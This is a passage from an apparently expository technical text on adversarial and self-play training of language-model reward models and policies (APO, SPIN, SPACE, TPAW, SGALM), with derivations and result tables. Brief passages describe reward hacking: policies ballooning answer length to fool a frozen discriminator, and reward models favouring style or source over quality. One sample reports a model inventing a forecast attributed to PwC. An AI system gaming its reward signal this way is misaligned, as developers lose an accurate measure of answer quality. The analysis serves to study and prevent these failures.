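Suppose the reward model gives the expert's answer 1.2 and the policy's answer 0.8. The gap is 0.4 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.513$. After some training, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.5) = 0.201$. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training pushes the scores apart, has fallen in magnitude from 0.40 to 0.18. If the objective were the raw difference in scores, the slope would have stayed at 1. The Bradley-Terry loss thus gives more weight to pairs that the reward model still gets wrong or barely gets right, although the slope never reaches zero.

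The weight $\beta_2$ sets how much the human pairs count. Cheng and colleagues found that it had to be fairly large to stop the reward model from overfitting the expert pairs.

### One round of the game

Each round trains the reward model first. The policy writes several answers to each prompt that has an expert answer. Each sample becomes the rejected answer in a new pair, and the expert answer is the chosen one, so four samples give four pairs with the same chosen answer. The reward model trains on these pairs and the human preference pairs while the policy stays fixed.

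The policy then trains on a different set of prompts, which need no expert answers. It writes four answers to each, the retrained reward model scores them, and any standard method can use the scores. Rejection sampling uses only the top answer, and DPO takes its pairs from the reward model's ranking. RRHF, which stands for "rank responses to align language models with human feedback", combines a ranking penalty with the rejection-sampling loss:

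$$\max\big(0,\; \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

The first term is positive only when the policy gives the lower-scoring answer more probability than the higher-scoring one.

In this procedure, the policy never trains on expert answers and learns about the expert only through the scores of its own answers. A reward model that badly overrates the expert therefore harms the policy only if the same error changes the ranking of the policy's four answers to a prompt.

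### The 2023 experiments

Cheng and colleagues used the HH-RLHF data, which had about 86,000 training prompts after cleaning. They used 20,000 for the reward model and 66,000 for the policy. GPT-4 supplied the expert answers. The policies were Alpaca-7B and Alpaca2, their name for LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's data. The reward models also had 7 billion parameters. These models are old and small by current standards, so the comparisons between versions of the method are more informative than the absolute scores.

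The expert answers came from several sources. About 5,000 calls to GPT-4 failed because the prompts broke OpenAI's content policy, so the researchers used stock refusals they had written themselves. Many other replies were bare refusals, so they asked GPT-4 "why?" to get something more informative. For the roughly 1,700 prompts that still had no reply, they used the better of the two answers in the original dataset.

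They tested each reward model on unseen human preference pairs and measured its calibration error, the average gap between the probability the model assigns to a verdict and how often that verdict is right.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Human pairs only, trained further | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| APO, one round | 66.7% to 67.1% | 0.033 to 0.037 |
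| APO, two rounds | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, three rounds | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| APO with the raw score difference | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| APO without the human pairs | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Human pairs from all 86,000 prompts | 72.3% | 0.010 |

Further training on the human pairs alone added only half a point, so extra training doesn't explain APO's gain. Human labels for the other 66,000 prompts raised accuracy by 9.3 points (last row). Three rounds of APO achieved nearly half that gain, 4.5 points, without any of those labels, using 20,000 mostly machine-written answers.

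Some of the gain may come from the reward model learning to favour refusals on harmful prompts. If each failed GPT-4 call was for a different prompt, about a quarter of the expert answers were stock refusals. Half of the test pairs concern harmlessness, and a model that favours refusals could predict many of those verdicts without becoming a better judge of anything else. The paper's accuracy figures combine the two halves of the test set, so they don't show whether this happened.

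To evaluate the policy, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca2. GPT-4 had also written the expert answers, so the comparison may have favoured APO.

| Training method | With the ordinary reward model: win / loss / tie | With APO: win / loss / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 35.8% / 20.9% / 43.3% | 36.4% / 21.4% / 42.2% |
| RRHF | 62.8% / 10.2% / 27.0% | 69.6% / 9.5% / 20.8% |
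| DPO | 68.9% / 14.9% / 16.2% | 74.2% / 14.9% / 10.9% |

With DPO, APO raised wins by more than five points by turning ties into wins, but losses (answers that were worse than before) stayed the same. With rejection sampling, one round of APO made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds only with rejection sampling, and the gap between APO and the ordinary reward model widened with each round.

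An adversarially trained reward model can improve rejection sampling. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports results on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. With 16 samples to choose from, the responses selected by an adversarially fine-tuned reward model beat human-written ones 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary reward model. With 128 samples, the advantage shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

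Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca2 directly on the GPT-4 answers. A separate reward model, trained on all of the HH data and two further preference sets, gave this model an average score of 2.31. APO scored 2.30 with RRHF and 2.63 with DPO, while DPO without APO scored 2.45. So using DPO mattered at least as much as using APO, and APO with RRHF did no better than fine-tuning directly on the GPT-4 answers.

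One ablation tested how to retrain the reward model, which normally starts afresh from LLaMA-7B in each round. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's reward model, the policy got its highest average score of any version in the second round, but training failed to align it in the third. The problem didn't show in the reward model's accuracy, which was 63.6% in the second round and 64.2% in the third. It did show in the calibration error, which had risen from 0.057 in the first round to 0.093, three times the error of a reward model that started afresh. A plausible cause is that each round widens the gap between expert and policy answers a little more, and starting afresh discards the accumulated excess.

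### When the policy's answer is better

A 7B model from 2023 rarely wrote better answers than GPT-4, so the automatic labels were probably right most of the time. They were less reliable for the 1,700 prompts whose "expert" answers came from the HH data, and for the stock refusals, which could easily be worse than a careful reply to a sensitive question.

Suppose that, with a stronger policy, 30% of the samples are in fact better than the expert's answer, and the reward model can't tell which ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Accurate labels would lead the reward model to it, because the average loss would be

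$$-0.7 \log \sigma(m) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-m),$$

which has its minimum of 0.61 at a gap $m$ of 0.85 and rises to 0.95 at a gap of 3. APO instead records a win for the expert every time, so the loss is just $-\log \sigma(m)$. That is 0.36 at a gap of 0.85 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. If the reward model can recognise the better samples, the error is worse. It should rank them above the expert's answer, and the loss trains it to rank them below.

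This error grows as the policy improves. The correct gap is 2.94 if 5% of the policy's answers beat the expert's, 0.85 if 30% do, and zero if 50% do. The automatic labels push towards a wider gap in every case.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe what a reward model learns from such pairs. With enough capacity, it orders answers by

$$\log \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\nu(y \mid x)},$$

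where $\mu$ is the probability that the expert writes the answer and $\nu$ is the probability that the policy does. Quality doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the score only to the extent that the expert writes good answers more often than the policy. In the following invented example, the expert and the policy each choose among three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Expert | Policy | Score |
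|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in the expert's style | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Equally good, in a plain style | 10% | 40% | -1.39 |
| Flawed, in the expert's style | 30% | 40% | -0.29 |

The plain answer gets the lowest score because the policy produces it four times as often as the expert does. If the policy samples only the second and third answers, rejection sampling will train it on the flawed one.

The scores here are finite because the expert and the policy sometimes write the same answer. Real answers of several hundred tokens almost never match, so a large reward model can find some difference in nearly every pair, and the gap between the two scores widens until training stops.

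Wiliński and colleagues' experiments show that recognising an expert's answer is quite different from choosing a good one. They asked GPT-5.1 to answer HH prompts, with some answers written for adults and some for children. For each audience, they trained a small classifier to separate these answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On new prompts, the classifiers ranked a random expert answer above a random policy answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They then used the classifiers to choose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers to the same prompt. A judge model preferred this choice to a random alternative in 58.2% of the cases where it had a preference (95% interval 54.4% to 61.9%).

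The 16 answers were often alike, which limited how much any selection could help, and Wiliński and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the modest result. But a policy always has to choose among its own answers, and the classifier's high accuracy came from telling those answers apart from expert ones. Developers whose discriminator separates expert and policy answers 90% of the time shouldn't expect it to rank the policy's own answers nearly as accurately.

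DPO on the same kind of pairs did worse. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GPT-5.1's answers as chosen and saved policy answers as rejected. The trained model won 46.9% of decided comparisons with the original model, and the interval included 50%. Plain fine-tuning on the same GPT-5.1 answers won 79.0%, so the answers contained much useful information that DPO didn't learn from the pairs. Source detection is one possible explanation, though DPO can fail for other reasons, such as poor settings. When DPO started from the fine-tuned model, it reached 82.0%, which was not clearly better than fine-tuning alone.

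### How the human pairs restrain the reward model

In the HH data, both answers in a pair come from an assistant language model, so a reward model can't tell from the source which one people preferred. A reward model that had learned only to recognise GPT-4 would give the two answers similar scores and have a loss of about 0.69 on each pair. To get a lower loss, it has to learn something about what the labellers liked.

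Whether this prevents source detection depends on the feature that gives the source away. Suppose GPT-4 always ends with an offer of further help and the policy never does. Suppose also that in every human pair one answer has such an ending, and that this answer wins 55% of the time. If $w$ is the number of points the reward model gives for the ending, the combined loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{1 + 0.55\,\beta_2}{1 + \beta_2}.$$

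The human pairs alone would make the ending worth 0.20 points. With equal weight on both kinds of pair ($\beta_2 = 1$), it is worth 1.24, about six times too much. Raising $\beta_2$ to 4 lowers this to 0.58. Without the human pairs, the ending's value would grow without limit. This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues needed a large $\beta_2$.

If the ending never occurs in the human pairs, the value the reward model gives it doesn't affect the loss on those pairs, and $\beta_2$ doesn't affect that value. The human pairs restrain only the features they contain, and a newer expert model is likely to have habits that don't appear in an old preference dataset. Such a habit does little damage while none of the policy's answers show it, because it doesn't affect the scores the policy trains on. Once a few of its answers show the habit by chance, the reward model ranks them first, and training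 makes them more common.

The second constraint in APO's objective doesn't rule this out, because the loss estimates it from the existing human pairs, none of which compares an expert answer with one from the policy. If the constraint covered every pair of answers, the reward model would also have to match human preferences on expert-versus-policy pairs, and the gap in the earlier example would settle at 0.85. But adding those comparisons would require the fresh labels that the method avoids.

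In the ablation without human pairs, training was much like generative adversarial imitation learning, and the reward model predicted human verdicts only 6.6 points better than chance. But training on both the human pairs and the same expert pairs gave accuracy about four points higher than human pairs alone. The human pairs may establish which differences matter to people, while the expert pairs supply more examples of those differences.

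Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared blind spots, and they call outside human preference data a strict prerequisite for training the two together. They also say that APO-style games force the evaluator to keep repairing its blind spots, but this is overstated. An automatically labeled pair repairs a blind spot only if the policy's answer really is the worse one, and it introduces a new error if the policy's answer is better.

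### Removing the clues to who wrote an answer

One remedy is to limit the discriminator's inputs. Wiliński and colleagues used eight features of an answer: its length, five topic proportions, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model. They also included the features' squares and products. Length helped identify an answer's source. When the researchers trained the discriminator once and then froze it, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert answers averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored an expert answer above a policy answer less than 8% of the time.

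They compared two ways of fixing this, both starting from a policy already fine-tuned on the expert answers. The figures are win rates against the original Qwen model, excluding ties.

| Discriminator | Frozen | Retrained during the run |
|---|---|---|
| With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Retraining kept answers near 648 tokens and restored the win rate, which supports APO's practice of updating the reward model in rounds. But removing the length feature worked almost as well, even with a frozen discriminator. Developers can do this only if they know which feature to remove, and a reward model that takes raw text as input, as APO's does, has no list of features to edit. With a short feature list, the policy also can't learn anything from the expert that the features leave out.

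Another remedy is to replace the expert answers on the chosen side. Wiliński and colleagues describe an earlier method, Inverse-RLignment, that takes its good examples from a policy fine-tuned on the expert answers and its bad examples from the same policy before fine-tuning. Because both sides come from versions of one model, fewer differences merely reflect who wrote the text. The discriminator still learns to recognise a source, since fine-tuning may change style as well as quality. Its good examples are also only as good as the fine-tuned policy.

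*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* re-labels the policy's answers instead. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, who developed the method, warn that treating every expert answer as good and every policy answer as bad teaches the reward model to judge style. They use questions with a definite final answer. The policy's reasoning counts as a good example if its final answer matches the expert's, and as a bad one if it doesn't. They also make bad examples by corrupting the expert's text, for instance by flipping a plus sign or changing a number in a calculation. The good and bad examples now each include text from both the expert and the policy, so authorship alone doesn't determine the label.

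They tested each step with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With answers labelled only by source, the trained policy solved 31% of the problems, and the correlation between an answer's reward and its correctness was 0.18. Re-labelling raised these to 56% and 0.47. Adding all the corrupted expert answers left the policy at 56% but raised the correlation to 0.54. It also increased the gain from using the reward model to choose among 16 answers, from 8 points with re-labelling alone to 18. The correlation between reward and correct formatting, a measure of reliance on superficial cues, fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

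This is the clearest evidence that labelling answers automatically by source can do real damage, but it comes from one small model and one benchmark. The re-labelling also had two effects at once: it made authorship a less useful clue, and the new labels indicated which answers were probably correct. The second effect may explain as much of the rise from 31% to 56% as the first. Matching final answers can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. The method has no obvious counterpart for the HH prompts or the student's email to a professor, where two good answers may have very few words in common.

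For open-ended prompts, developers could soften the labels. If people compared 400 expert-versus-policy pairs and preferred the policy's answer in 30%, developers could use the loss with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from the earlier example, which stops widening the reward gap at 0.85. The standard error on that 30% would be about 2.3 points, so a small sample is enough, but they would have to repeat the comparison as the policy improved. Softening also treats every pair alike, so it limits how strongly the reward model favours the expert without identifying the pairs in which the policy's answer was better.

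Dropping doubtful pairs is more selective, but it requires a way to find them, and the current reward model does this poorly. When it scores a policy answer above the expert's, the answer may be one of the good 30%, or it may be an exploit that the reward model overrates. Dropping all such pairs would remove many wrong labels, but also the exploits that the retraining is meant to catch. Human labellers could instead judge only those pairs, which would cost far less than labelling everything the policy writes.

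## A policy that acts as its own discriminator

APO needs two networks, a policy and a reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model for both jobs. Its method, SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), takes human demonstrations as the chosen answers and has the previous version of the model write the rejected ones. The current version tells the two apart using its likelihood ratios, which measure how much more or less probable each answer has become since the last round. Like APO, SPIN assumes that the policy's answer is the worse one.

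### From the game to the loss

Let $\pi_t$ be the model at the start of a round. A discriminator $f$ gives each answer a score, and it tries to score demonstrations $y$ as far as possible above the model's own answers $y'$:

$$\max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_t}\big[f(x, y) - f(x, y')\big].$$

This is the Wasserstein critic's objective without the Lipschitz constraint, so the discriminator could improve it without bound by pushing the scores of the model's answers towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the logistic (Bradley-Terry) loss to the gap, as APO does.

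The generator has the usual KL-penalised objective, with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so the exact solution is again $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \exp(f(x, y)/\beta)$. For an arbitrary $f$, there may be no setting of the model's weights that produces this distribution. SPIN gets around the problem by allowing only discriminators of the form

$$f_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}.$$

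With this $f$, the exponential equals $\pi_\theta/\pi_t$, the two copies of $\pi_t$ cancel, and the best generator is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Training the discriminator therefore produces the next generator as well, and one loss covers both players:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right).$$

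This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the chosen answer, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the last round's model as the reference. A round has four steps:

1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer to each prompt in the demonstration set.
2. Each of these answers becomes the rejected half of a pair with the demonstration for the same prompt.
3. A copy of $\pi_t$ trains on the pairs with the SPIN loss, while the original stays frozen as the reference.
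4. The trained copy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and writes the rejected answers for the next round.

DPO, by contrast, usually makes a single pass over pairs that a person or a stronger model has judged. Chen and colleagues' theory also covers other decreasing convex losses, such as the hinge loss, but only the logistic loss gives SPIN the form of DPO.

### The first step of a round

When a round starts, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_t$ are the same model. Both likelihood ratios are 1, their logarithms are zero, and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The gradient for one pair is then

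$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big].$$

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score. Its average over samples from the model itself is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

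The rejected answers therefore add noise to the first gradient but don't change its average, which is $\beta/2$ times the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

After that, the two methods differ. The rejected answers still come from $\pi_t$, which is no longer the model being trained, so their average score is no longer zero and they start to push the model away from the answers it used to give. The loss also gives less weight to pairs with a wide gap. Any advantage SPIN has over further fine-tuning with comparable settings must come from these later steps.

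### Where the game stops

Chen and colleagues prove that a model whose answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations is a global minimum of the loss, so the game can stop there. The proof uses symmetry. If both answers in a pair come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be in the chosen position. A model that creates a gap of 1 between them has a loss of 0.313 in one order and 1.313 in the other. Its average loss of 0.813 is worse than the 0.693 it gets by not changing.

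Conversely, if the distributions differ, then for some value of $\beta$ the current model is not the minimum. Both results assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the demonstration distribution exactly.

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't make a model better than its demonstrators, because training stops when the model matches them. If demonstrators answer a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time, a model that matches them will too. If the model was already right 80% of the time, training lowers its accuracy, because the rejected answers, which come from the model, are correct more often than the chosen ones, which come from the demonstrators.

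The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds reach the stopping point. With the logistic loss, the exact result of a round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a prompt with only two possible answers, each round therefore multiplies the distance between the model's log-odds and the demonstrators' by $1 - 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the model matches the demonstrators after one round. With $\beta = 5$, the distance shrinks by a fifth each round. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $-9$, so the model overshoots and lands nine times as far away on the other side. At that setting, a model that gives the right answer 50% of the time, with demonstrators at 60%, would jump to 98% after one round and fall to practically zero after the next.

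Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in every round except the last, when they used 5. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, so such large swings are unlikely, but the calculation shows why the rounds can be unstable. It also suggests how a model might temporarily outperform its demonstrators, if their most common answer is right and a round of training makes the model give it more often than they do.

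### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. The "human" answers in this dataset came from OpenAI's Turbo models, so the trained model's answers could at best match the quality of theirs. The researchers drew 50,000 prompts and ran four rounds of training, each with two epochs (passes over the data). From the second round on, they also reused the previous round's rejected answers, which made 100,000 pairs. All four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors.

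The table shows the average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public benchmark collection, and the individual scores on three of them. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

| Model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 |
| One more epoch of fine-tuning | 57.23 | 44.39 | 25.85 | 57.89 |
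| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 |
| DPO from the starting model | 61.31 | 55.19 | 33.43 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, then DPO | 64.05 | 60.07 | 37.98 | 59.68 |

More than three quarters of SPIN's gain came from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, while MMLU fell slightly. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations, rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds. Training for longer on the first round's pairs levelled off below the second round's result, so the fresh rejected answers helped.

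The DPO model trained on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN used no such judgments, and it was half a point behind the DPO model after one round and ahead after two. But DPO on the same pairs still added 0.89 points to the finished SPIN model, so the judgments contained information that the demonstrations did not. Five of the six tests are multiple-choice, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model people would prefer. Both the model and this version of the leaderboard are now obsolete.

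Some of the sample answers show what the model was imitating. Asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel, the starting model invented exact percentages. The demonstration said it had no current data and mentioned buses, and after one round the model gave a similar answer without percentages. For a question about economic growth in Horsham, the model again learned to say it had no current data. The demonstration gave no figures, but by the third round the model was adding a precise growth forecast that it attributed to PwC.

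### Swings between rounds

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that SPIN's official code differs from the published algorithm. It draws the rejected answers evenly from the last two models instead of only from the latest one. In the example with two answers, after the jump from 50% to 98%, the average of the last two models gives the right answer 74% of the time. The next exact round still drops the model's chance of giving the right answer, but to about 8% instead of practically zero.

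Alami and colleagues generalised this to a history of any length. At the extreme, the rejected answers come equally from all past models, which game theorists call fictitious play. They also added a pull towards the model from before the first round, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, by splitting the KL penalty in two:

$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

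This is equivalent to using a single reference model proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$, a geometric mixture of the two. The normalising constant cancels in the DPO loss, so the change is easy to make. It is also small at the chosen value of $\alpha = 0.95$. If the latest model gives an answer 98.3% of the time and the base model gives it 50% of the time, the mixture gives it 97.9% of the time. Below $\alpha = 0.8$, the model stayed too close to the base model to improve much.

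They tested these changes on Google's small Gemma-2B model, using UltraChat demonstrations. With the pull towards the base model, drawing rejected answers from the last two models raised the leaderboard average from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third. Drawing only from the latest model left it almost unchanged, at 46.63 and 46.69. More than half of the final difference came from GSM8K, so the benefit may be narrow. The evidence for the pull itself is weaker, because it comes only from charts in which the regularised model does better in some MT-Bench categories, such as humanities. In the regularised version, fictitious play improved writing but slightly hurt reasoning.

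With these changes, the first step of a round also no longer matches fine-tuning. Answers from an older model don't have an average score of zero under the current one, so they immediately push the current model away from the older model's tendencies.

### Demonstrations that lose probability

The SPIN loss depends only on the gap between the two likelihood ratios, so it can fall while the demonstration becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the demonstration by 2 and that of the model's own answer by 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 0.4 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. But the model is only 14% as likely to write the demonstration as before, and the lost probability may have gone to answers that appear in none of the pairs.

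Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, observed this during SPIN training, when the scores of both kinds of answer fell and the gap widened only because the model's own answers fell faster. SPACE uses noise-contrastive estimation, with the model's old answers as the noise. It classifies each answer separately as real or synthetic, and with equal numbers of both, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) - \log \sigma\!\left(-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right).$$

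The SPACE loss starts each round at $2 \ln 2$, or 1.386. In the example, the fall in the demonstration's probability raises the first term to 2.127, while the second term drops to 0.002. The total of 2.129 is higher than at the start, so SPACE penalises a change that SPIN rewards. The first expected gradient still points in the same direction as the supervised fine-tuning gradient.

The SPACE experiments used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and five rounds of two epochs, starting from Mistral-7B. The average covers ten benchmarks.

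| Round | SPIN, average | SPACE, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 37.68 | 37.68 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 38.29 | 41.32 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 32.85 | 45.41 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 40.26 | 45.55 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 34.87 | 45.84 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 34.70 | 46.02 |

SPACE also raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, from 23.63 to 35.90. Generating three synthetic answers per demonstration instead of one improved the average score by about a point in the first round, but the advantage disappeared by the third. The extra answers more than doubled the computing time.

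Wang and colleagues explain SPIN's instability with an extreme case. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the SPIN loss is constant and every setting of the weights is optimal. This holds for a single pair, but a model that matches the data distribution can still write an answer that differs from the demonstration. Chen and colleagues' symmetry argument shows that the loss then favours leaving the model unchanged. SPIN therefore shares SPACE's guarantee that a model which matches the data will continue to match it. The exact solutions of SPACE and of SPIN with $\beta = 1$ also both reach the data distribution in one round. SPACE's practical advantage is more likely to come from keeping the demonstration's probability from falling.

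The starting model matters here too. SPIN was meant for a model that has already trained on the demonstrations, and this version of Mistral-7B had not. Wiliński and colleagues' DPO run, which was close to a single round of SPIN, also did well only when it started from a model already fine-tuned on the expert answers. A loss that can lower the probability of demonstrations does the most harm to a model that has not yet learned them.

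Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, did start from fine-tuned models, and there SPIN held most of its gains over four rounds. Their own method, TPAW, combines past opponents with protection for the demonstrations. The rejected answers come from the three most recent models, and each of these also serves as a reference. The current model therefore has three likelihood-ratio scores for every answer, one against each past model $\pi_j$:

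$$P_j(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_j(y \mid x)}.$$

If a demonstration's score is zero or negative, meaning it is no more likely than it was under that past model, TPAW multiplies the score by 6. In the running example, this lowers the demonstration's score from $-0.2$ to $-1.2$, while the rejected answer stays at $-0.6$. The gap falls from 0.4 to $-0.6$ and the loss rises from 0.513 to 1.04, so training now pushes strongly to restore the demonstration's probability.

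A second weight sets how much each of the three comparisons counts. It is proportional to $e^{-\gamma m_j}$, where $m_j$ is the gap measured against past model $j$ and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Gaps of 0, 1 and 2 would get weights of 51%, 31% and 19%, so the comparison that the current model handles worst counts the most. Li and colleagues added this weight because the current model has already trained against the older opponents and could overfit to them.

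The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The DPO models used UltraFeedback preference data. The figures are average scores on the original leaderboard (V1) and its harder successor (V2). Those for SPIN and TPAW were measured after four rounds.

| Method | Qwen, V1 | Qwen, V2 | Llama, V1 | Llama, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.28 | 13.40 | 63.93 | 17.69 |
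| DPO | 58.55 | 13.50 | 64.79 | 17.91 |
| SPIN | 57.61 | 14.14 | 64.88 | 19.60 |
| TPAW | 57.76 | 14.64 | 65.77 | 20.84 |

TPAW's lead over SPIN is small for Qwen and about a point for Llama. DPO remained ahead on the original leaderboard for Qwen. When Li and colleagues instead trained Qwen on GSM8K's own solutions, its score rose from 51.25% to 56.94% with TPAW and to 54.59% with SPIN. Removing the team of past models lowered performance more than removing either of the weights. A team of more than three did slightly worse, probably because the earliest models write weak answers from which the current one learns little. Li and colleagues also say the quality of the demonstrations limits the method, as the stopping theorem implies for SPIN.

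### One model in both roles

SPIN's discriminator never reads an answer and gives a verdict. Its score is a by-product of how the model's probabilities have changed. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, made the discriminator explicit in a method called SGALM. As generator, the model sees four real examples from the training set and writes a new one, including the question. As discriminator, the same model reads an example and says in one word whether it is "Real" or "Fake". The score is the probability of the first word as a share of the two:

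$$D(z) = \frac{p_\theta(\text{Real} \mid z)}{p_\theta(\text{Real} \mid z) + p_\theta(\text{Fake} \mid z)}.$$

Each round updates the same weights twice. The discriminator's update raises $D$ for real examples and lowers it for generated ones. The generator's update uses reinforcement learning to make examples with a high $D$ more likely. Each update treats the other role's output as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the discriminator's loss by writing worse examples, or the generator's loss by judging badly.

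Wu and colleagues criticise SPIN for penalising a correct answer merely because its wording differs from the demonstration. SGALM partly shares this problem, since its discriminator is also trained to classify every generated example as fake, however good it is. But the generator's update depends on how generated examples score relative to one another, so a good one can gain probability even if its absolute score is low.

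That comparison was essential. Before training, the model gave real and generated examples almost the same average score, 0.992 and 0.985. After one round, real examples averaged above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2, though Wu and colleagues saw no obvious pattern distinguishing the generated ones. Real examples from the test set scored about as high as those from the training set, so the model had not just memorised the data. It had probably learned to detect the source, as the classifiers of Wiliński and colleagues did. Standardising the scores within each batch kept the generator's update useful even though generated examples had a low average score.

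The tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, science questions (ARC-Challenge) and short Python programs (MBPP). The margins of error are between one and two points.

| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.95 | 48.04 | 72.37 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.61 | 51.39 | 71.60 |
| SPIN | 69.29 | 48.85 | 71.21 |
| SGALM, discriminator update only | 69.83 | 49.24 | 73.15 |
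| SGALM, generator update only | 70.58 | 52.58 | 73.54 |
| SGALM, two separate models | 72.65 | 51.65 | 76.26 |
| SGALM | 72.71 | 53.02 | 75.10 |

On GSM8K, both updates together did better than either alone. On ARC-Challenge, the lead over fine-tuning is close to the margin of error. Two separate models did about as well as one, so sharing the weights mainly halves the resources needed for training. SPIN generates new answers only to existing questions, whereas SGALM also generates new questions. This probably helped because the training sets are small, with about 120 examples for MBPP.

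In theory, the SGALM game also ends when generated examples match the real data, so it has the same limit as SPIN. In practice, the generator repeated certain themes. By the fifth version of the model, 28% of its maths problems began with "A bakery". Wu and colleagues argue that this is not mode collapse, because the problems soon diverge and the untrained model showed a similar pattern.

The discriminator also helped choose data. Wu and colleagues generated eight times as many maths problems as they needed, kept the eighth that the discriminator scored highest, and used them to train a smaller Qwen model. The smaller model scored 57.16% with real data alone, 58.25% with an equal amount of synthetic data added, and 59.73% with four times as much. Unfiltered problems from the original model lowered the score to 54.25% at the largest amount. Part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered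 results may come from SGALM's better generator. Filtering by majority vote among eight answers to each question, which needs no discriminator, also avoided the drop but ended at 57.65%.

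## Searching for answers a reward model wrongly scores high

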